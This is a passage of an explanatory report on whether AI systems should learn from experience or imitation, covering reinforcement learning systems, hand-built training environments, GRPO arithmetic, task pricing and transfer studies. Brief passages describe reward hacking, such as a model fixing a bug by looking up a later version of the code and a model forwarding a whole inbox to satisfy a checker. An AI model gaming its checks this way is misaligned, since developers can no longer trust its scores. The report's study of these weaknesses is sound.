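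Patel doesn't fully accept the comparison with evolution. According to thezvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he answered that evolution had to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, so it must mostly have produced an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Pretraining puts an enormous number of facts directly into the weights. The zebra shows that DNA can also supply a working skill, but Patel's point still weakens the analogy, because no animal inherits anything like an encyclopaedia. Karpathy's practical argument still holds, since it requires only that pretraining gives later learning a good start.

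### Whether children imitate

Patel suggested that children begin by imitating and learn from experience later. Sutton disagreed, saying that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and that psychology recognises no basic animal learning process called imitation.

Part of the disagreement is about the term "supervised learning", in which the system receives the correct output for each input, as a language model does when it sees the next token. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a child who hears "Paris" doesn't receive the correct output, because nobody can tell her which muscle movements will produce the sound. Karpathy accepts this distinction, since an animal may watch a demonstration but nobody operates its limbs. He thinks a closer equivalent to a demonstration for a language model would be to put a worked example in its input and reward it for solving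 a similar problem. According to a comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Sutton's denial makes sense only within his own strict theory of learning.

Studies of young children support Sutton on early movement. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph et al., 2012) found that toddlers at play averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, which looks like trial and error. Evidence that newborns copy facial gestures has also become doubtful. *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek et al., 2016) tested 106 infants at four ages up to nine weeks and found no reliable imitation of any gesture. Researchers who had reported such imitation dispute the analysis.

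Older infants clearly do imitate. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but only 21% did if she had been holding a blanket around herself, as if the rest had concluded that she used her head because her hands were busy. Horner and Whiten (2005) found that three- and four-year-olds copied steps in opening a box even when they could see that those steps did nothing. Chimpanzees left those steps out.

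Sutton seems right that people don't learn by anything much like next-token prediction, but wrong if he means that imitation is unimportant. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning. He thinks that researchers who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence. But squirrels don't do science or build computers, which are the abilities AI developers most want.

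How children learn doesn't determine how machines should learn. Sutton himself told Sequoia Capital that animal learning is a source of inspiration, not a constraint.

### Three systems that learned from their own attempts

Several recent systems combine human data with experience, and Silver and Sutton cite two of them as signs that the new era may have begun.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. DeepSeek started with a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. Instead, the model made many attempts at mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems, and a program rewarded it for correct final answers and for marking off its reasoning from its answer. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% when it took the most common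 of 64 answers. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples before training its main model, R1.

R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, but people wrote the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a single language model invents its own problems, which are small programming tasks, and tries to solve them. Each task is to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check that the task is valid and the answer is correct.

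If the model solves a task in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the reward for inventing that task is 1 − *s*, except that a task it never solves gets 0. A task solved one time in four gets 0.75, and one that is always solved gets 0. As the model improves, it has to invent harder tasks to keep getting the reward. This partly answers Javed's question about the engineers' holiday, because nobody has to pick out the useful synthetic data, though people did choose the three types of task and the programming language.

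The average score of a 7-billion-weight model designed for programming rose by 10.2 points, from 40.2 to 50.4, on a set of programming and mathematics tests. The gain was smaller with 3 billion weights (5.7 points) and larger with 14 billion (13.2 points), which is the relationship with scale that Sutton looks for. But the "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the reinforcement learning, and the model had already been pretrained on trillions of tokens of text and code.

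Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, it combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. The network suggests steps, a search explores them, and each proof that passes the check becomes training data. Silver and Sutton say that it started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. The Decoder describes the hundred million as proof steps rather than whole proofs, which would be much less mathematics.

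At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which is a silver-medal score and one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get. Silver and Sutton wrote that AlphaProof had eclipsed human-centred approaches. Three months after their essay appeared, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores with proofs written in ordinary language, so AlphaProof's advantage didn't last. Those models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so they are poor examples of imitation alone.

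| System | What came from people | What it learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Pretraining text, problems and the means of checking answers | Its own attempts at the problems | AIME accuracy up from 15.6% to 71.0% |
| Absolute Zero | Pretraining text and code, three types of task | Tasks it invented and its attempts at them | Average score up from 40.2 to 50.4 |
| AlphaProof | Pretraining text, about 100,000 proofs, problem statements | Its own search for proofs | Three of six Olympiad problems |

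These results support Patel's view that imitation can prepare a model to learn from experience, and Silver and Sutton's claim that self-generated data can take a system further than human examples alone. There is a separate dispute about how much of the improvement is new ability and how much is more reliable use of existing ability. The results don't test Sutton's stronger claim that a system would do better without starting from human examples, because all three systems started from them. All three also relied on exact checks, and none kept learning from a long stream of real-world experience.

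According to Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford trained two small models from scratch, without starting from human data. One model writes short programs that produce sequences of symbols, and earns a reward when the sequences help the other learn to predict. With more compute, the second model got steadily better at predicting real text, images, music and DNA that it had never seen. The training also helped it learn faster from real data afterwards. The researchers stress that the method cannot teach facts about the world, such as that Paris is in France, so a model would still need another way to learn them. But the method might one day replace part of what pretraining provides, such as a general ability to find patterns.

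### Companies founded on experience

Silver left Google DeepMind to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company betting on reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* gives its aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) notes that the company had no established commercial product when it raised the money. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). In September it confirmed six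 senior hires, including three who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

Ineffable does not appear to have published any research results by then. That is only weak evidence against its approach, since the company was less than a year old, but the money it raised is not evidence for the approach. Investors presumably backed it because of Silver's record with AlphaZero, which learned games whose rules fit on a page.

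Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab, which is also at the planning stage. They hope to produce much better algorithms for continual learning within a couple of years. Their long-term target is a trillion-weight system that keeps learning on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current technology.

Induction Labs, a smaller company, does claim a result. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* describes a model that explores a computer terminal on its own and reaches up to five times as many different situations as a model that follows a fixed strategy. The company used only this experience to train a second model to predict how a terminal responds, and says the second model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulation benchmark. As Sutton asked, this model predicts what will happen rather than what a person would say. But the figures are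 the company's own, the article is promotional, and the claim to have used no human-supervised data covers only that stage of training. Li, a co-founder, says the industry is right to move towards reinforcement learning but still relies too heavily on people to build the environments its systems learn in.

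## Hand-built training tasks and what they imply

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks, and AI companies pay people to build those tasks. A program can generate endless games of Go, but office work rarely comes in a form that a model can attempt repeatedly and a program can mark. Companies therefore buy hand-built task data: simulated websites, tasks with automatic checks and experts' worked examples. Some people take this spending as a sign that language models don't learn the way people do, while others regard it as the next stage of scaling.

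### Inside an RL environment

An RL environment combines a task, a simulated setting to act in and a checker that scores the result. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) describes one built around an imitation mail program. It works like an ordinary inbox, but a script can fill it with whatever messages a task needs, so it can start empty, with a few threads about a project deadline, or with a large backlog.

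Suppose the task is to forward three unpaid invoices to the firm's accountant. The model sees a screenshot and responds with clicks and typing. When it stops, the checker reads the mailbox and gives a score between 0 and 1, perhaps a third for each invoice that went to the right address. The environment then resets to its starting state. Many copies of the model can attempt the task at once, because each works in a separate session and can't see the others' changes.

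Writing a good checker is harder than it looks. A model could forward the entire inbox to the accountant and still get full marks, unless the checker also looks for messages that shouldn't have been forwarded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers look only at the final state and so can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive one that produces the same result.

Researchers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers can also use the same environments to test models, or to collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them.

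### One training step

One popular training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's work on mathematics. The model attempts the same task several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. In the version that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) sets out, the "advantage" of attempt *i* is

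*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ is the mean reward of the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model tries the invoice task eight times, with a reward of 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise, and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

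Training then raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the six failures, in proportion to these numbers. Training also limits how much the model changes in one step. For example, once a token in a successful attempt has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further brings no benefit in that step. A separate penalty stops the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

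The method doesn't identify which action made an attempt succeed or fail. If the model clicked on the wrong menu during a successful attempt, that click gets +1.73 along with everything else. Comparing many attempts helps to separate the actions that matter from those that don't. If all eight attempts begin by opening the inbox, the adjustments to that step roughly cancel, because two successes at +1.73 offset six failures at −0.58.

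The advantages depend on how many attempts succeed:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If the model's attempts at a task all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. A task is useful only while the model solves it sometimes but not always, so someone has to keep supplying harder ones.

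Interviews by Barber and Denain, published by Epoch AI in early 2026, show how developers manage the difficulty of training tasks. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. At 2%, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

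### At most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail result carries very little information, however much work went into the attempt. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in one result, measured in bits, is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This reaches its maximum of one bit when *p* is one half. It falls to 0.81 bits when the model succeeds a quarter of the time, and to 0.14 bits when it succeeds 2% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the attempt.

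In his article for Oxford AIGI, Ord compares this with pretraining. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but much of the next token is predictable from the text before it, so he estimates that each token provides a model with about 3 bits for most of pretraining. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem might take 10,000 tokens, and an attempt at a long software task might take a million. By his estimate, a million tokens of pretraining text provide about three million bits, while a million-token attempt at a pass-or-fail task provides at most one bit.

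Ord stresses that these are upper limits and that a model may learn less. Partial scores help only a little, since a checker that gives one of six possible scores can supply at most 2.6 bits. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether an approach worked is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of what a model learns from the web is the exact wording of hasty comments.

A pretrained model can already produce thousands of sensible steps in a row, so reinforcement learning mostly has to select among things the model can do. That may take far fewer bits than learning to write, so the problem may be less serious than it seems. But the limit helps explain why developers need so many tasks and attempts, and it is why Ord worries about breadth.

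### Who builds the tasks, and what they cost

The first tasks were in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories and found that demand was growing for ordinary office work, such as updating customer records or filing an expense report. The builders include specialised start-ups, of which SemiAnalysis counted more than 35, and data companies such as Surge and Mercor that can quickly recruit experts. AI laboratories also have their own teams, and some software companies probably help build environments around their products.

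Prices vary widely. The price below for a copy of a website comes from SemiAnalysis, which says OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. The other prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| What the laboratory buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| A typical task | $200–2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | Up to about $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
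| Sole rights to an environment or task | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

Contracts often come to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a quarter. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the prices above, a billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and 5 million typical tasks if none of it went to the simulated software. That sum is still much less than laboratories spend on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026.

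Experts' time is a large part of the cost. AfterQuery, a data company that claimed in 2026 to be earning at a rate of more than $100 million a year, says the most useful data takes a person eight hours to produce. It also says that the supply of experts now limits progress more than compute does, though it has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells experts' work. Barber and Denain's interviewees had more trouble managing experts than finding them. Contractors may secretly use a language model to do their work, and a task may need several rounds of checking before it is safe from reward hacking. In one known hack, a model asked to fix a bug looks up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

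Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that laboratories should pay more for each task. They assume that a model attempts each task 64 times in a training run, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, so the compute costs $480. Using the task in five training runs brings that to $2,400, which would be foolish to spend on a $100 task. If each attempt provides at most one bit of information, each bit costs at least $7.50 in compute.

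The three run Mechanize, which sells carefully made tasks. The $15 price is what customers pay for a model's output, and is probably well above what it costs a laboratory to produce. Redwood Research estimates that the compute for a hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000. Erdil and colleagues also predicted in August 2025 that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, but most of the prices Barber and Denain heard about some months later were lower. Still, the argument that expensive compute justifies careful tasks is sound, even if the right figure is a few hundred dollars.

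### Patel's dilemma

To Patel, all this spending suggests that something is missing. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, says that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make the rehearsals pointless, or they won't, in which case artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. By AGI he means something like a system that could fully automate 95% of knowledge work. His argument about the laboratories has four steps:

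1. A system that learned as people do would not need to rehearse skills such as using a browser or building a financial model in Excel.
2. Laboratories pay heavily for their models to rehearse those skills.
3. They would not do so if they expected such a system soon.
4. So they do not expect one soon.

Patel's argument has a third step that he doesn't state. To conclude that AGI really is some way off, he also has to assume that the laboratories are right and that AGI requires learning of this kind.

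One of Patel's illustrations is a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Patel thinks this reply misses what makes workers valuable, which is that they can learn such a task from a few comments by a colleague. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, he argues, and nobody is going to build a training programme for every small task in every workplace.

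He finds robotics even more telling. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with little practice, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. Yet companies have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

### The comparison with expert systems

Patel draws on the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people attribute to better algorithms comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese language model that does far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having what he calls a practically identical design and training set-up. He credits the improvement to more data, and to data that more closely matches the skills developers measure. Millidge admits he offers no detailed evidence. He suggests training old and new designs on old and new data, with the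 same compute each time, to see which change matters more.

Millidge then compares the present with the era of expert systems such as PUFF, which ran on hand-written rules. Experts used to explain their thinking so that engineers could program it, whereas now they write out examples of their reasoning and developers train models to imitate those examples. He came to expect AGI slightly later, because a system that needs so much carefully made data seems to lack a "critical core of learning".

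The comparison with expert systems fits experts' worked examples better than RL environments. When a bookkeeper records how she completes an expenses sheet, she supplies her method, much as the lung specialist did for PUFF. A checker that compares the finished totals defines only what counts as success, so the model can find a method she never thought of. In that respect it resembles the rules of Go, but office work needs a new checker for almost every task, while one set of rules covers every game of Go.

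The comparison with expert systems may depend on whether training on one task also helps a model with others. PUFF's 55 rules about lungs were no use to a program that diagnosed infections. If training a model on invoices also makes it better at contracts, each new task is worth more than the skill it was written to teach. Otherwise, developers are repeating the expert-systems era at greater expense.

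### Amodei's reply

Amodei thinks training on some tasks does improve performance on others. In their interview in early 2026, Patel asked him why companies build environments to teach models to use Slack if models will soon learn on the fly. Amodei would not speak for other companies but said the aim was not to cover every skill. He compared this training to the move from GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow range of text, to GPT-2, which was trained on broad web text and could do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression.

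Reinforcement learning also began with a narrow range of tasks, mainly mathematics competitions, then spread to programming and is now spreading to many others. Amodei expects generalisation to follow, as it did before. On this view, the Slack environment is like one web page in GPT-2's training data, which was no sign that OpenAI meant to teach every fact separately.

This is a good answer to the second step of Patel's argument, because it gives laboratories a reason to buy tasks beyond the skills those tasks teach. But what laboratories buy only partly fits this explanation. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on what is valuable and what they can measure. A laboratory that wanted only variety would probably buy fewer spreadsheet tasks and more unusual ones. But one researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should build on common skills, which makes more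 sense if the buyer hopes for general ability.

The comparison with GPT-2 is also limited because breadth will be much harder to get in reinforcement learning, even if it works just as well. OpenAI could automatically collect web pages that people had already written on an enormous range of subjects. In reinforcement learning, somebody has to build each environment, and each attempt in it yields far less information than the same amount of text.

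In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel treats Amodei's prediction as an open empirical question. He asks whether spending a trillion dollars on environments would produce a system that could advise a Texas politician in 1948 better than Lyndon Johnson's own instincts did. He suspects not, partly because Amodei had told him that models trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was explaining a technical limit on input length, so his remark is weak evidence about whether practice at office work would help in politics.

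### Teaching a skill once

Another reply is that teaching a skill once, before release, costs less than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers. Suppose a thousand tasks are enough to teach a model some accounting software, and each costs $1,000 to buy and $2,400 in compute. The total is $3.4 million. If a million firms would otherwise each spend $10 having their own copy learn the software, teaching it in advance saves $6.6 million. Spending $3.4 million to teach a model one firm's list of forty expense categories would make no sense, and Patel thinks people underestimate how much of a job consists of such local knowledge.

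This reply shows that a company might teach skills in advance even if its models could learn on the job, but it doesn't explain why the teaching takes a thousand hand-built tasks. If one copy of a model could learn the software as a person does, from the manual and a few days' use, the company could give what that copy had learned to all the others. Patel counts this sharing among the main advantages AGI would have.

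Patel's first step is also a little too strong. Human pilots rehearse in simulators because mistakes in the air are so dangerous, and a human-like AI system might rehearse some things for the same reason. But pilots need far fewer attempts than models do, so this doesn't affect his main point.

### What spending says about expectations

The third step, which infers what laboratories expect from what they buy, seems the weakest. A company may want a better product next quarter whatever it thinks will happen in five years. Suppose its managers see an even chance of a human-like learner within two years. If $1 billion spent on tasks now brings in $2 billion of extra revenue before then, they should spend it. The purchase shows only that they don't expect such a learner before the tasks have paid for themselves, which could take only months.

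Patel partly anticipates this. He says that a laboratory hoping to automate AI research wouldn't need to teach its models to make slides like a consultant, so the training shows what the laboratory really expects. That would be convincing if laboratories had only one aim, but they also have customers who make slides, and revenue from them helps pay for the research.

Spending is only indirect evidence of how close AGI is, because the people who run laboratories could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about their own models. Patel would have a stronger case if he argued from what the models need rather than from what these people expect. A model lacks something if it requires thousands of attempts to learn what a person learns in an afternoon.

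### Automated researchers and Kokotajlo's collective

Some people who expect AGI within a few years admit that present methods are clumsy, but hope to use them to build an automated AI researcher that would discover a better way to learn. Patel finds this very implausible, because the automated researcher would lack a child's learning abilities yet have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century.

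Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied in a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the automated researcher would only have to speed up the usual research process. In his example, continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace. If models can soon do nearly all the programming and help analyse experiments, then a few years from now the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take only one to three. Children learn better than language models but don't speed up research by writing software, so Patel's comparison between them is less decisive than it sounds. Kokotajlo's numbers are only illustrative, however, and don't establish how much faster programming would speed up research as a whole.

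Kokotajlo's other suggestion, which is more relevant to hand-built tasks, is to think of a whole organisation of AI systems rather than one model. By talking to customers and studying failures, the organisation might notice that its members are bad at something. It could then build suitable environments, train on them and update every copy, doing the work of thousands of engineers. Even if it needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, 20,000 copies collecting experience at once could learn it 20 times faster than a person, provided that they didn't all have the same experiences.

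If this worked, the models would still need to rehearse, but the organisation would learn new jobs quickly without anyone outside it building the tasks, a possibility that Patel's dilemma leaves out. Kokotajlo himself points out that such an organisation couldn't learn to win a war this way, because it can't send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

### Tasks that can be repeated

Patel generalises that limit in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argues that for training to work well, developers must be able to check the result and to run many attempts in parallel, from an identical starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. He calls the second property "grindability".

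His example is computer use, meaning the operation of ordinary software through the screen. Its results are easy to check, since an order either went through or didn't, yet he says that progress has been much slower than in programming. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software and ask each to add the same feature, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Developers also can't reset a real site exactly between attempts. These obstacles have created a market for copies of real sites.

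Computer use is an imperfect test of Patel's idea. He mentions two other reasons for slow progress: models see far less good visual data than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up a million tokens of a model's input. Progress was also not all that slow by the middle of 2026. Wang and colleagues list scores of 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks.

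The argument is stronger for work that nobody can replicate. Patel mentions building a business, winning a court case and getting a candidate elected. Each takes months or years, and nobody can rerun the same election with a different slogan to find out what made the difference. GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the mean reward across attempts. With a single attempt the two are equal, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Other reinforcement learning methods can learn from one attempt by comparing its result with a prediction, but they need many different attempts before those predictions are useful. Patel concludes that in such fields a system must be able to learn from very little data.

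Amodei could accept all this and still disagree about what it implies. If practice on repeatable tasks produces a general ability to plan and adapt, a model wouldn't need to train on elections. Patel's condition limits which tasks developers can train on directly, but it doesn't settle how far the resulting abilities will generalise.

### Environments written by AI

In 2025, Redwood Research doubted that AI systems would soon build good environments with little help. It guessed that this might take about three years, with substantial gains before then. Several groups reported progress in 2026. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to produce 32,112 tasks in 110 environments (16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications). They say an expert needs hours to write one such task by hand.

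Their method splits each task between two agents. One sets up the starting state and a solved version. The other writes the checker from the task description and may inspect both states, but it can't see how the first agent produced them, because the checker might then just test whether a model had followed the same steps. The checker must give 0 to the starting state and 1 to the solved one, and a scan rejects obvious cheats, such as code that awards marks because a file exists. The agents get five rounds to succeed. A panel of language models then rejected about 3,100 of the surviving tasks, and trial runs removed another 1,278 that were impossible or too easy.

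Wang and colleagues trained two models on about a third of the tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, the smaller model improved from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, which used websites the models had not trained on, they gained 3.7 and 2.0 points, respectively. Both models had first imitated successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model. After that stage alone, the smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, so imitation alone doesn't explain its improvement on that test. However, the researchers ran each of the largest experiments only once, and the replica websites leave out login procedures, network delays and other everyday obstacles.

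Wang and colleagues also tested whether the variety of environments matters. With 3,000 training examples, using 80 environments gave modestly better results than using 10, and doubling the number of examples from the 80 helped considerably more. They conclude that more examples can't substitute for more environments, but their experiment doesn't establish this because they never tried the larger number of examples with only 10 environments. The experiment gives a little support to Amodei's emphasis on breadth.

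Other projects have cut the cost sharply. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) generated 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees, about eight cents each, compared with the $200 or more that laboratories pay for a task. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), Chae, Park and Ritter used language models to copy real websites. They report that agents trained on the copies also did better on sites they had not been trained on.

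But cheap environments are often bad. A researcher told Barber and Denain that people use AI to produce buggy websites that are no good for training. *AutoGym* (2026) finds that tasks generated in a single pass often have complicated wording but are easy to solve. Checking and repair can help, though in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study that generated 500 websites for shops, banks, hospitals and other organisations, the gains levelled off after three or four rounds.

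Whether such environments still count as hand-built depends on how much new human work each one needs. In *CUA-Gym*, people designed the procedure and used statistics on occupations and software to decide which programs to imitate. Agents then did nearly all the work for each new program. This is much closer to what Sutton recommends than paying an expert for every task, because a developer can turn more compute into more tasks. It also partly answers Javed's question about the engineers' holiday. But the agents still depend on models that learned from human text, and they copy software whose behaviour people have already specified in detail, which nobody has done for the behaviour of voters.

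AI-written environments therefore weaken Millidge's comparison more than they weaken Patel's argument. Expert systems stalled partly because people had to write every rule, whereas the human labour needed to build training environments is falling quickly. But a model that practises on 10,000 machine-made tasks is still rehearsing, and a new employee can learn to forward invoices without that rehearsal.

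## Whether training on some tasks improves others

AI companies buy training tasks partly in the hope that training a model on some will make it better at others. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, says the laboratories' main research bet is that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments should become a general problem-solver. Companies publish little about whether this is working, but researchers have tested parts of the idea on small, openly available models. They find that training on a task helps a lot with harder versions of it, but usually only a little with unfamiliar tasks.

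### Three things called generalisation

Suppose a developer has trained a model to forward unpaid invoices to an accountant. People might say that it generalises if it can do any of these:

- forward the right invoices from an inbox it has never seen, which is a new example of the same task;
- clear a year's backlog full of duplicates and disputed bills, which is a longer and harder version;
- check a contract or plan a delivery route, which is a different kind of task with its own tools and rules.

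Amodei's reply to Patel depends on transfer to different kinds of task.

The terms used to describe training are just as imprecise. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that "environment scaling" can mean more attempts at a fixed set of tasks, more tasks under the same rules, or new worlds with different rules. It adds that the performance of today's agents often collapses when the rules change.

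### Changing the rules of a familiar task

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two tasks whose rules changed after training. The input always stated the current rule. In a card game where the player combines four cards to make 24, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, navigating city streets, the model learned to give compass directions, then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

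The researchers started with a Llama model with 11 billion weights and compared reinforcement learning with further imitation of worked examples. These are the scores under the changed rules:

| Task | Starting score | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown in a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
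| Directions, from pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of games solved, and the direction scores are the share of individual steps that were correct. Imitation made the model worse on every test, probably because it kept answering the way the examples had taught it, regardless of the new rule. Reinforcement learning helped on every test, though the model still failed 85% of the card games. The tests were also variants of tasks the model had practised, so the results are weak evidence about how training affects work on contracts or delivery routes.

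The study's title slightly oversimplifies, because reinforcement learning worked only after an initial stage of imitation had taught the model to answer in a consistent format. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also notes that small models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers sometimes match or beat models trained with reinforcement learning.

### From mathematics to other subjects

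Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not made similar gains in other subjects. Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, while another learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer.

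| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
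| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved all of these scores, which is encouraging for Amodei. But some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. The model had only been pretrained, so it may have failed many questions because it didn't answer in the expected form, and any training that taught it that form would raise its score. The researchers also calculate that the average relative gain on other reasoning tests was about 80% of the gain in mathematics, but nearly nine-tenths of that average comes from ACPBench, where the starting score was very low.

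One likely reason the methods have different effects is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, whereas imitation trains it to match another model's wording. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed token probabilities much less than imitation did, and changed the model's internal activity on mathematics problems less than half as much. But the two methods changed internal activity almost equally on the non-reasoning tests, where imitation did the most damage, so that measure doesn't explain the damage.

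For each of six subjects, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 problems. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from another subject. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program will do only when trained on those subjects directly.

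Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, programming and science, so a little practice in any subject brings out what the model already knows. If that is right, transfer should be weakest for the unfamiliar work where developers most need it. Cheng and colleagues also found that removing problems that were too easy or too hard improved results in the subject the model practised but reduced transfer to others. Developers routinely remove such problems, so they may be giving up some breadth to teach each skill faster.

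### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

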